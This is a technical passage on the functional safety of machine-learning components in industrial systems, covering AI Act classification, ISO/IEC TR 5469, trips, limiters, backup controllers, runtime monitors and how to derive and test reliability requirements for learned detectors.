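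The final guidelines may clarify this but cannot settle it. The opening chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Until the final version is published, a manufacturer can use the draft's reasoning but should apply it to the amended Act.

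The draft also interprets the condition about third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards throughout. In the European Commission's reading, choosing that option does not by itself take an AI system out of the high-risk class. Osborne Clarke think this broad reading captures more AI systems than businesses may have assumed.

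### Usage levels and technology classes

The legal classification is binary, but engineers need finer categories to choose development methods. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 provides these by combining two scales. The usage level describes how the AI relates to a safety function, and the technology class describes how far existing functional safety methods can deal with the AI. The examples in this table come from the reactor and the forklift.

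| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Person detector that triggers the forklift's brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions about its function | Network that looks for wear in the reactor's trip valve and reports it |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that generates the logic of the reactor trip |
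| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | Tool that helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Reactor controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, thanks to separation and control of its behaviour | Network that predicts next month's pallet orders |

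AI belongs to technology Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. A small model might qualify if it has only a few physical inputs and an engineer can interpret every parameter. In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties that the component needs and find methods that achieve them. In Class III, the existing standards are not enough and engineers cannot both name the properties and find methods that achieve them.

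The recommendation depends on the combination of class and usage level. For Class I, developers apply the existing standards much as they would to other software. For Class II, they need an additional set of requirements suited to the component and its usage level. Much of the technical report provides material for this set, including test methods, supervision by a simpler function, and redundancy. For Class III, the report offers no adequate set of methods, so it doesn't support using such a component where safety depends on it. At level D, the AI itself needs no special safety requirements, whatever its class, but someone still has to show by ordinary methods that the separation works.

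This makes the distinction between Class II and Class III the most important one. A developer who wants to use a camera network in a safety function has to argue that the known methods reduce the risk enough, and the scheme does not include that argument. A "Class II" label on a data sheet is therefore not a test result.

The technical report can only inform, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set requirements, although it ranks below a full international standard. It has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. All three were still drafts in 2025, so anyone citing them should check which version is current. The specification will matter more than its rank suggests, because the draft of the next IEC 61508 relies on it for some AI software.

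### What the scheme leaves out

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, object in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that TR 5469's usage levels rank AI by its possible influence on the safety function and ignore the risk that comes from the whole system and its application. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, published the article while TR 5469 was still a draft.

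The levels do not rank components by danger. A person detector that brakes a three-tonne forklift is at level A1, and so is one that brakes a parcel cart moving at walking pace, which might bruise an ankle. The reactor's controller is at level C, below the parcel cart's detector, even though the hazard it influences is a bursting vessel.

IEC 61508 accounts for the risk of the application through the hazard analysis and the safety integrity level (SIL), so it is mostly right to say that the scheme need not account for it too. The truck's stop function might need SIL 2, and the cart's only SIL 1 or no SIL at all.

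The defence is valid only if the assessor sets the SIL separately from the usage level and technology class, which only help to choose methods. The table of recommendations has no column for the SIL, so a reader who uses it alone will treat the truck and the cart the same way.

Steimers and Bömer also object to the technology classes. The classes depend only on whether a technology complies with existing or future functional safety standards, and the report was written because those standards lacked AI content. The classes don't reflect the technology's particular features, so a Class II label doesn't show whether the difficulty is an opaque model, a changing environment or too little data. Steimers and Bömer would rather start from the report's own chapter on the properties and risk factors of AI systems. That seems a better starting point for an engineer who has to decide what to test,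 though the classes are still a quick way to check whether the usual standards are enough.

### The reactor and the forklift under both schemes

The person detector is the easy case. It is a safety component in law, and at usage level A1, because its purpose is to stop the truck before it hits someone, which matches the robot cell almost exactly. It belongs to Class II at best.

The reactor's controller has no safety purpose, so its classification depends on the failure test. A bad controller causes more demands on the trip. If the temperature reaches the limit once a year instead of once in ten years, and the trip has a PFDavg of 0.005, the expected frequency of hazardous events rises from one in 2,000 years to one in 200 years. In its draft, the European Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard and aims the failure test at systems that control or influence hazardous processes,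 which suggests that such a controller does endanger people. But the Commission also considers the product as designed, and a manufacturer could argue that the trip is part of that design.

The argument fails if the controller can cause a hazard that the trip does not cover. Suppose the controller keeps the reactor too cold while still feeding it. The reaction slows and unreacted material builds up in the vessel. When the temperature recovers, that material can react all at once. The trip closes the feed valve at the limit, but the material that drives the runaway is already inside. Unless some other safeguard prevents the build-up, the controller is a safety component under any reasonable reading of the failure test.

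Under TR 5469, the controller is at level C for overheating because it changes the demand rate of the trip. If the plant relies on the controller to prevent the build-up, however, that task is a safety function, and the controller is at level A1 for it. Its few physical inputs may put it in Class I or Class II. Separately, the AI Act could cover the controller only if it is part of a product under one of the listed laws, such as the law on pressure equipment.

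The forklift's planner can also cause harm in the version with the laser scanner. Suppose the brakes slow the truck by 1 m/s every second, so that stopping from a speed *v* takes *v*²/2 metres, ignoring reaction time. The engineers assumed a top speed of 1.5 m/s, from which the truck stops in about 1.1 metres, and set the scanner's zone to 2 metres. If the planner commands 2.5 m/s, the truck needs about 3.1 metres to stop. It reaches a person standing at the edge of the zone while still moving at 1.5 m/s, even though the scanner and the brakes have worked correctly.

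If nothing else limits the speed, the planner performs part of the safety function and belongs at level A1. A fixed speed limiter would move the planner to level C, because its routes would still affect how often people end up in front of the truck. Even then, the planner may legally remain a safety component, for example if it can take a corner so sharply that a raised load falls on someone.

| Component | Purpose test | Failure test | Usage level |
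|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Yes | Yes | A1 |
| Reactor controller | No | Probably yes; certainly if no other safeguard prevents the build-up | C, or A1 for preventing the build-up |
| Forklift planner | No, unless its maker presents it as protecting people | Yes without a speed limiter; probably yes with one | A1 without a speed limiter, C with one |

The law can thus put a person detector in the same category as a planner with a speed limiter, while TR 5469 places them at opposite ends of the scale for how much an assessor has to examine. The schemes also differ on tools. A program that generates the reactor trip logic is at level B1, but the AI Act's definition does not cover it because it is not a component of the product. The network that checks the trip valve for wear is only at level A2, yet the Commission lists detecting worn safety-related parts among its examples of safety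 functions.

IEC 61508 counts damage to the environment as harm, while the AI Act's definition of a safety component covers only harm to persons and property. A controller whose worst failure is a solvent spill into a river could therefore need a safety function under the standard without being a safety component under the Act.

### Labels and overlooked hazards

Many wrong classifications start from a component's name. Names such as "assistant", "optimiser" and "comfort function" can misleadingly suggest that nothing depends on the component, as the lane assistance shows. If the forklift's manufacturer chose the camera variant to avoid needless stops, the project file might well call the detector a productivity feature, even though it determines whether the truck brakes for a person.

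A component labelled "advisory" may also be part of a safety function. If a learned model only displays an estimate of the reactor's temperature, but the plant counts on an operator to shut the feed by hand when the estimate gets too high, the estimate is part of the safety function because IEC 61508 includes critical human actions. Labels can also overstate a component's safety role. A brochure promising that the planner "keeps your staff safe" is evidence of a safety purpose because it is promotional material, even though the engineers may never have designed for that purpose.

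The other common error is to look for safety functions only among the protective devices. The trip and the scanner are easy to find because they were installed for safety. The cold reactor and the fast truck are harder to find because in both cases the intended function creates the hazard while the protective device works as specified, and a list of the project's safety functions will not include them.

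A better method is to list the component's outputs and ask what could happen if each were wrong, late, missing or stuck at its last value. The planner's outputs are a route and a speed, and the controller's are the feed and the cooling. For each dangerous case, the engineer then names the safeguard that covers it and checks that the safeguard does not rely on the learned component. If any dangerous case lacks such a safeguard, the learned component is performing a safety function, regardless of the description in its data sheet.

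## Separating the safety function from the intended function

A safeguard protects people from a learned component's errors only if those errors cannot disable the safeguard. Process engineers had this problem long before machine learning, because ordinary controllers fail too, and staff often change the controllers' settings. They solved it by keeping safety functions independent of ordinary control. A reactor's automatic shutdown, for example, works the same way whether the controller is a few lines of code or a neural network, so the plant can use a learned controller without proving that it never makes a dangerous mistake.

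### What independence requires

IEC 61508 lets engineers treat a control system as ordinary equipment, even if its failures place demands on a safety function, provided they meet four conditions. They must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures of the control system, and keep it separate from and independent of every safety-related system. They must also assume a rate of more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and demonstrate that the control system achieves that rate. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* (2025) reproduces IEC's summary of these conditions.

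The plant cannot claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years, for an ordinary controller, however good its record. If the engineers allow for one dangerous failure every two years, they need about six years of operation without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, because a controller with exactly that rate has a 5% chance (e⁻³) of running for six years without a dangerous failure. Combining the records of several identical reactors would shorten the wait, but retraining the controller makes it doubtful that any of the earlier record still applies.

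The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), since replaced by a later edition, set out the separation rule for process plants. The control system must either be qualified to the standard or be kept separate and independent enough that the safety system remains intact. If one system performs both kinds of function, everything in it that could impair a safety function must meet the requirements of the highest SIL involved, which makes sharing a system with a large neural network very unattractive.

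The IEC also gives a test of adequate independence: neither a failure of an ordinary function nor programming access to its software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. Programming access matters especially for a learned controller, because every update requires someone to load new parameters. If the laptop and password used for those updates can also change the trip's limit, the trip is not independent, even if it has its own sensor and valve.

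The words "to the extent that" allow considerable latitude. The notes to the rule allow the two systems to exchange data, and even to share devices if a control failure cannot compromise the safety function. In a podcast, the consultancy Kenexis calls this "immediate backpedaling" on separation. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements that plants use.

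| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing: each has its own logic solver, network and engineering tools |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program both |
| Common | The logic solver, and sometimes the processor in it |

In 2017, integrated systems were becoming more common, while systems with a common logic solver were still rare. Suppliers of both types build diversity into the hardware and software, and a third party certifies it. But the certificate doesn't cover the people who design, change and maintain the system. The 61508 Association warn that the same team may end up doing this work for both the safety function and the intended function, and prefer separate teams, documents and test procedures.

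The association favours separation partly because control systems change far more often than safety systems. This reason is especially strong for a learned controller, which its makers may retrain several times a year. If the trip is air-gapped, they can retrain the controller without changing the trip's hardware, software or test records. They still have to check the assumptions about the controller that the trip depends on, above all the demand rate.

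### The independent trip

The trip is the simplest of the four common ways to put a learned component under conventional protection. When the temperature passes the limit, the trip's logic unit cuts the current that holds the feed valve open, and a spring closes the valve. A power failure also closes the valve, which is the safe state. Under IEC's rules, the trip then normally keeps the valve closed until somebody resets the trip, and operators have a button that closes the valve without going through the logic unit.

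The learned controller plays no part in any of these steps, but its commands could be strange at the moment of the reset. While the valve is shut, the controller commands feed and measures no flow, which may be rare in its training data. Restarting the reactor by hand or with a conventional controller is safer.

The trip's weakness is that it does nothing until the temperature reaches the limit, and then it stops production and perhaps spoils the batch. A plant whose controller makes frequent mistakes would benefit from something that intervenes earlier and more gently.

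### The limiter on commands

A limiter sits between the learned component and the machine. It passes on commands within fixed bounds and replaces any others with the nearest permitted value. The IET expects that many applications will need a deterministic, rule-based layer of this kind to keep an AI component within safe limits.

For the forklift, the speed bound follows from the braking distance of *v*²/2 metres, so a clear zone of *d* metres permits a speed of √(2*d*) m/s. The 2-metre zone permits 2 m/s and a 3.5-metre zone about 2.6 m/s, before any allowance for reaction time. A truck with a switchable scanner zone can therefore drive faster in open aisles, but the safety circuit has to confirm independently which zone is active. It should also measure the speed at the wheels, because a truck on a ramp can go faster than the planner commanded.

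Limiting each command separately is not enough if a combination of commands can be dangerous. A high feed rate may be safe with full cooling, and low cooling may be safe with little feed, but a high feed rate with low cooling can cause a runaway reaction. The reactor's limiter therefore needs a rule that covers both, such as a maximum feed rate for each level of cooling, and someone has to derive that rule from the chemistry. If the plant's safety depends on the limiter, the limiter is a safety function and needs its own SIL.

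### The switch to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the process most of the time, with a simple, conventional controller as backup. A decision unit monitors the process and switches to the backup before the process becomes unsafe. Runtime assurance is a broader term for this and similar designs. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) recommend such a backup for systems that have to keep operating. They consider a simpler controller without AI more robust than a second AI model.

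The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. The decision unit has to act while the backup can still recover, so it has to allow for the worst command the learned controller could give before the switch. Suppose the trip acts at 180 degrees, the temperature can rise by at most 2 degrees a minute, and the decision unit checks it every 30 seconds. The temperature can then rise by 1 degree between checks. If it rises by another 6 degrees after the backup opens the cooling fully, the switching threshold can be no higher than 173 degrees.

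Temperature alone is not enough to judge whether this reactor is safe. In the cold case from the previous section, the reactor is at 120 degrees and looks safe, but it contains enough unreacted material to run away later. The decision unit therefore also needs an estimate of how much material has gone in and how much has reacted. The estimate can be simple and pessimistic, but engineers must be able to defend the model behind it.

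The decision unit also needs a rule for switching back to the learned controller. If it switches back at 172.9 degrees, the two controllers may alternate every minute, so designers usually require the process to stay well inside the safe region for a while first. The reactor will probably produce less under the backup than under the learned controller, but much more than it would with its feed shut off. The backup also reduces the number of demands on the trip. If the plant relies on that reduction to meet its safety target, the decision unit and the backup need an assessment too.

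### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

A monitor can check the outputs of a learned component directly against a rule that correct outputs should satisfy, whereas a limiter checks commands and a Simplex decision unit checks the state of the process. In FAME, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment of Yang and Wang, engineers first write the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. A program then turns the rule into a small monitor that reads the component's inputs and outputs while the component runs. If an output breaks the rule, the monitor triggers a fixed response such as slowing down, switching to a backup or stopping.

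Yang and Wang tested FAME on a pedestrian detector, the neural network YOLOv4, in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule covered any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object remained there, the network had to detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time.

In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed without any sign in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). In one case, a low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive images. The monitor detected that the pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

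These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. At 95% confidence, the monitor could miss up to 21% of failures. Yang and Wang calculate that it could also raise false alarms on up to 3.6% of ordinary runs. At that rate, a forklift that makes 200 trips a day would brake unnecessarily about seven times a day.

The experiment's definition of failure is a more serious limitation. Yang and Wang measured the network's reliability against the same rule that the monitor checks, so the 93.5% is not a detection rate for failures in general. The rule also applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians. If the network fails to detect a person, the monitor has nothing to check.

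In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check that rule because its data include where the pedestrians are, but a monitor in a real car can check it only if another sensor can recognise people.

Yang and Wang also argue that FAME could help certify AI under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, whose grades run from ASIL A to ASIL D. They suggest pairing a network in an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that meets, for example, ASIL B. The standard lets developers split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements for independent parts, but the network must then meet ASIL B itself. If it can't, the monitor and the stopping mechanism must meet the full ASIL D requirement,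 which they cannot do if the monitor cannot detect people.

### A robot arm for Hitachi

Designers can combine several of these protections. A German research institute built a safety architecture for Hitachi around a learned motion planner for industrial robots (*Fraunhofer IKS's Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion (2026)*). In the test task, a simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered the shared space in various ways. The planner had learned its movements by trial and error, which did not guarantee that they were safe.

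The institute started from a list of general AI risk factors, worked out which of them affected this robot, and chose a countermeasure for each. The countermeasures protect, monitor or check the planner while it runs. Together they form an "AI Safety Envelope", which is meant to turn an unreliable planner into a reliable subsystem.

Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and measured how often the robot finished safely and how often it completed its task. Each countermeasure improved safety, and all together improved it more than any one alone, which suggests that they address different errors. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely anyway, so the robot completed fewer tasks. The institute judges this loss of productivity acceptable. Its summary gives no figures for either rate, so a manufacturer cannot tell whether the remaining accidents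 are rare enough for a safety function, or whether the stops would be tolerable on a particular production line.

### An update that leaves the trip unchanged

As the IET also warns, a learned controller can make a plant less safe simply by placing more demands on its safety system. At the reactor, a single update can be enough to cause this.

Suppose the trip develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 0.01 a year, and technicians test it once a year. Its PFDavg is then 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. With the old controller, the temperature reaches the limit once every two years. An update improves the yield by running the reactor hotter, so the temperature reaches the limit six times a year.

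For an accident to happen, the trip has to develop a fault and a demand has to arrive before the next test. If a fault arises when there is still a time *s* to go until the test, the chance of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−*Ds*), where *D* is the number of demands a year. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the test interval *T*. Averaging over the interval and multiplying by the fault rate gives

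accidents per year = 0.01 × (1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*))/(*DT*)).

This assumes that demands arrive at random, that the test finds every fault, and that technicians repair the trip immediately after a failed test or an accident.

| Demands a year | Demands × PFDavg | Accidents a year | Chance that a demand finds the trip failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0048 |
| 0.5 (old controller) | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.0043 |
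| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |
| 6 (new controller) | 0.03 | 0.0083 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The update raises the expected frequency of accidents from one in about 470 years to one in about 120 years. If the plant's target is at most one accident in 200 years, the plant met it before the update but no longer does. The trip is unchanged and still passes its yearly test, so an assessor who examined only the trip's documents would find nothing wrong.

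### Why multiplying by PFDavg stops working

At six demands a year, the usual multiplication gives 0.03 accidents a year. That is impossible, because the trip develops only 0.01 faults a year and each fault can cause at most one accident before somebody repairs it. King gives a more extreme example in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, where multiplication gives two accidents a year for a function that faces 100 demands a year and fails once in 25 years. King's formula is slightly simpler than the one above and gives 0.0022 and 0.0095 accidents a year for the two reactor controllers, which leads to the same conclusion.

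The multiplication gives the wrong result because PFDavg assumes that a fault remains until the next test. When demands are frequent, the first demand after a fault usually comes before that test. It causes the accident and reveals the fault, so there are no further demands on a failed trip. With the new controller, the trip is in a failed state at only about one demand in 720, compared with one in 200 according to PFDavg. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, derives an average PFD that accounts for this, and proposes using it, or the resulting accident rate, for both low and high demand.

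Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that, at high demand, the engineer therefore has to ask how often the system fails, not how likely it is to be in a failed state when a demand occurs. The change is gradual, and the table shows that multiplication already gives a result about a third too high at one demand a year. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) modelled a two-channel system and found that the standard PFD formulas become far too pessimistic between low and high demand.

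A pessimistic estimate can lead a plant to buy the wrong equipment. If the accident rate is calculated by multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg, meeting the target of 0.005 accidents a year with six demands a year requires a PFDavg of about 0.0008, which means SIL 3. But a trip that fails at most 0.005 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, meets the target at any demand rate, and that is only SIL 2. The existing trip fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which puts it in the SIL 1 band as a high-demand function, although it was in the SIL 2 band as a low-demand one.

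The update also affects the hardware requirements. At SIL 2, IEC 61511 accepts a low-demand function that a single hardware fault can disable, but, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out, a high-demand function must keep working with one fault. Retraining the controller may therefore mean that the plant needs a second thermometer and a second valve.

The existing trip meets the target up to about 1.6 demands a year, so a cheaper remedy would be to make the controller less aggressive and keep demands within that limit. The developers could also add a backup controller. If it handled 90% of excursions, it would reduce demands from 6 to 0.6 a year and accidents to about 0.0025 a year. Testing the trip every three months would instead reduce accidents to about 0.0048 a year, though Lundteigen and colleagues warn that frequent tests disrupt operation and wear out the equipment.

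If a controller's makers expect to retrain it often, it seems best to choose a trip whose failure rate is already below the target accident rate, because then no increase in the demand rate can push accidents above the target. Otherwise, the plant should count how often the trip acts. At the old rate of one demand every two years, three or more demands would occur by chance in only about 1.4% of years, while the new controller would typically cause three within six months.

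High-demand functions are unusual in process plants but not rare. King collected five sets of safety functions from oil and gas, chemical and pharmaceutical plants. Of the 273 functions, 8 were in high-demand mode. None of these figures relates to learned controllers.

### Shared sensors, power and settings

Two functions that appear separate on a diagram may still share a part. Suppose the plant saves money by using the same thermometer for the controller and the trip. If the thermometer sticks at a low reading, the controller heats the reactor further and the trip does not activate. The same fault has caused the overheating and disabled the protection against it. The IEC therefore prohibits such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

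Sharing a thermometer between the controller and the trip can greatly increase the calculated accident rate. Assume that the thermometer accounts for a quarter of the trip's dangerous faults, or 0.0025 a year, and that each of these now leads to an accident. The other 0.0075 faults a year still lead to an accident only if there is a separate demand, and with the old controller they cause about 0.0016 accidents a year. The total is 0.0041 accidents a year, nearly twice as many as with separate thermometers.

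Power and other utilities can create the same problem. The forklift's planner and stop function share a battery, which is acceptable if springs apply the brakes when the power fails. If the brakes need power to engage, the IEC requires a back-up supply and a way to detect power loss. To protect against common-cause failures, *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, recommends independent utilities and different technologies, such as a relief valve alongside an electronic trip.

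Settings are easier to overlook. In a plant that makes several products, the safety trip may need a different temperature limit for each recipe. If the learned controller chooses the recipe and sends the limit to the trip, a wrong choice can raise the limit just when the trip is needed. The IEC notes that a control system becomes safety-related if its failure can interfere with the safety system in this way. An operator should choose the limit, or the trip should check the choice against something the controller cannot change.

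### When stopping is not safe

Most of these designs depend on a safe state that a simple device can reach. The IET gives air travel as an example of a benefit society would lose if every safety-related system had to fail safe, since an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. Even in the reactor, closing the feed valve does not help once too much unreacted material has built up.

In such cases, the safety function has to keep controlling the system, which favours a backup controller over a trip. That works if a simple controller can do the job, as it may for an aircraft flying straight and level. It is much harder if the job requires recognising things. If a car's camera network fails on a motorway, for example, the backup controller needs to get the car to the hard shoulder, so it must be able to find the hard shoulder and detect any car in the way.

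### Hazards that a simple sensor cannot recognise

The forklift's scanner can protect people without recognising them because the truck can safely stop for everything. This becomes impractical at higher speeds, since a car that braked hard for every plastic bag on a motorway would soon cause a collision. The scanner also detects only what crosses its beam near the floor, so it can miss someone leaning out of a rack with their feet outside the zone.

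A camera network could recognise that person, but the safety function would then depend on learned perception. The National Academies conclude that learned components have significant error rates and that current ones fall short of safety-critical standards. They recommend that a system act cautiously when it is uncertain, for example by slowing down when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. This helps only if the network's output indicates uncertainty, so it does not help with a confident mistake like the statue.

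Using a second learned component as a monitor brings some of the same problems. A novelty detector, for example, is supposed to raise an alarm when the input is unlike anything in the training data. But according to the National Academies, networks learn only the features they need for their training task, so the detector may miss a new kind of object if it differs in a way that never varied in the training data. Two networks trained on similar images may therefore fail on the same inputs, and running them on separate computers would not make their failures independent.

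### False trips and bypasses

A safety function that acts too often may not stay in service. Each false trip loses the plant a batch, and the forklift's needless stops delay deliveries, so staff under pressure may start to bypass the function during start-up or busy periods, intending to turn it back on. Yang and Wang also note that false alarms can be dangerous in themselves, as when a car brakes suddenly on a clear road.

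Even short bypasses can cause more accidents than faults in the trip itself. If operators bypass the trip for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, and take no other precautions, then with six demands a year, an average of 0.06 will occur during a bypass. This would cause about seven times as many accidents as the trip's own faults. The real effect could be worse, because people tend to bypass a trip when the process is unsettled and demands are most likely.

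The IEC requires designs that minimise the need for bypasses, with key locks or passwords on the bypass switches and an alarm or procedure to alert the operator. These measures make a bypass harder to start and harder to forget, but they do not remove the reason for it, which may be a learned controller that keeps causing the process to trip.

### Should learned components stay out of safety functions?

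The best argument for keeping learned components out of safety functions is that conventional ones already work and engineers can show why. The reactor trip has a complete specification, known failure rates and a test that takes an afternoon. Learned perception is far less reliable than frequent demands require. If somebody steps in front of the forklift three times an hour, a SIL 2 rate of at most one dangerous failure in a million hours allows only one failure in three million encounters. FAME's monitor missed two failures out of 31. In 2003, IEC ruled out AI in logic solvers that a plant wanted to accept for SIL 2 based on earlier use, and in 2024 IET still questioned whether AI could replace conventional safety systems.

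This argument is convincing where a conventional function can detect the hazard. If no conventional function can, excluding the learned component either leaves detection to a human, who also makes mistakes, or leaves people without protection.

Supporters of learned safety functions can build on this. The IET accepts that AI may detect previously undetectable threats and may make more reliable decisions than people where human judgement is prone to error. A person detector could recognise the worker leaning out of the rack. If it also prevented needless stops, staff would have less reason to disable the protection. A rule that excludes such a detector because it sometimes fails could cause more deaths than it prevents.

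The manufacturer can get much of this benefit by adding the detector to the scanner instead of replacing the scanner. If the truck stops when either device reports something, a miss by the detector leaves the truck no less safe than with the scanner alone. The manufacturer then mainly has to show that the detector cannot block the scanner's signal and does not cause too many false stops. If the truck stops only when both devices report something, a miss by the detector prevents the truck from stopping even when the scanner reports something, and somebody can be hurt.

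The addition is clearly worth having, but a truck that stops for either signal still stops for cardboard boxes, and avoiding those stops may have been the reason for buying the camera. The truck can avoid them only if the detector can overrule the scanner, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the detector itself is reliable enough. The manufacturer needs the same proof where no conventional sensor can recognise the hazard. In both cases, the architecture can reduce how much depends on the learned component, for example by lowering the truck's speed, but it cannot remove the need for that proof.

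## Setting and proving requirements for a learned safety function

In the camera variant of the forklift, the truck brakes for a person only if the learned detector detects one. The manufacturer has to work out how good the detector needs to be before anybody can prove that it is good enough. Setting this requirement takes some arithmetic and several debatable assumptions. Proving that the detector meets it is harder, because a test on thousands of images can provide much less evidence than one would expect from the number of images.

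### From tolerable accidents to missed images

The hazard is a truck hitting somebody who has stepped in front of it. Suppose the manufacturer decides that one serious collision in 10 million operating hours is tolerable. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, would then have one such collision about every two years. The truck is slow and people can usually jump aside, so the engineers assume that only one in ten failures to stop ends in a serious collision. They also reserve half of the permitted failures for the camera, computer and brakes.

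| Step | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of serious collisions | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Failures to stop that end in a serious collision | 1 in 10 |
| Permitted failures of the whole stop function | 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2 |
| Half of these, for the detector's misses | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| People stepping in front of the truck | 3 per hour |
| Permitted failures per encounter | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 6 million |

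The truck drives at 1.5 m/s and needs about 1.1 metres to stop, so it has about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to brake for a person 2 metres away. That is enough time for five images at ten a second. Using the filter from the crouching workers example, the truck brakes if the detector reports a person in at least three of the five images. If the misses are independent and the detector misses the person in about 0.26% of images, the filter fails once in 6 million runs. The old detector in that example missed 2%, and with it this truck would fail to brake about once every 4,300 hours.

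At the opposite extreme, where the detector misses the person in either all five images or none, the permitted miss rate is itself one in 6 million, about 15,000 times stricter than 0.26%. The requirement on the network therefore depends more on how its misses cluster than on any figure in the table.

Some of those figures are also independent of the detector. If a new planner doubles the number of encounters, the permitted failure rate per encounter halves, so the engineers have to record the encounter rate as a condition of the requirement. They also need a separate limit on false reports, or staff may bypass the function.

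### A warning for pilots

Pai does the same kind of derivation for the system that warns pilots about no-entry signs, where the target is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed warnings per sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed 3-second reaction time, and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the twelve images.

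If the system requires *k* detections before it gives a warning, it stays silent when the network misses the sign in at least 13 − *k* of the twelve images. With a miss probability *p* for each image, and independent misses, the probability of that is

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 13 − *k* to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. Pai then looks for combinations of *k* and *p* that meet the target.

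| Detections required out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.7% |

A lower threshold lets the network miss more images but also lets false reports trigger a warning more easily. Pai chooses a threshold of six detections and permits the network to miss 10% of images, which leaves a margin. At that rate, the system misses about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of signs, a quarter of the target.

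The margin also determines the size of the test. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on *n* independent samples is likely to be from the true value:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the tolerated difference and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. Because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors, it requires more data than most cases need. The usual normal approximation gives about 6,800.

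Pai accepts that twelve successive images are not independent, but argues that the calculation is still valid for setting requirements. It is not valid for proving that the network meets them, so the developers have to use real image sequences and check the rate of missed signs as well as the rate of missed images. The rate of missed signs is the important one, because a network could miss 10% of images by missing every image of one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target for missed signs.

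Pai's derivation also assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign, and it leaves out false reports, which makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### Why successive images are not independent

As in the example with the crouching workers, misses cluster because a person's posture, clothing and lighting hardly change in the tenth of a second between two images.

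*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fraunhofer IKS project on a detector that is meant to stop a robot arm when a person comes near but let it carry on when an automated vehicle does. Three ceiling cameras watch the arm from different angles. In a test on 2,520 images containing 7,532 manually labelled people, the detector missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. The test set deliberately included difficult cases, such as hidden or fully covered people, so the miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

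The target was performance level b, which permits fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Performance levels, which run from a to e, are the machinery standard ISO 13849's counterpart to SILs. Kurzidem and colleagues calculated that 0.2518⁹ is below 10⁻⁵, so combining nine successive images would meet the target, provided the images are statistically independent and the detector makes no systematic errors.

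The calculation compares a probability per sequence of images with a rate per hour. To get a rate, the engineers would have to multiply that probability by the number of times people approach the arm each hour. With nine images per sequence, even three approaches an hour would give about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too many.

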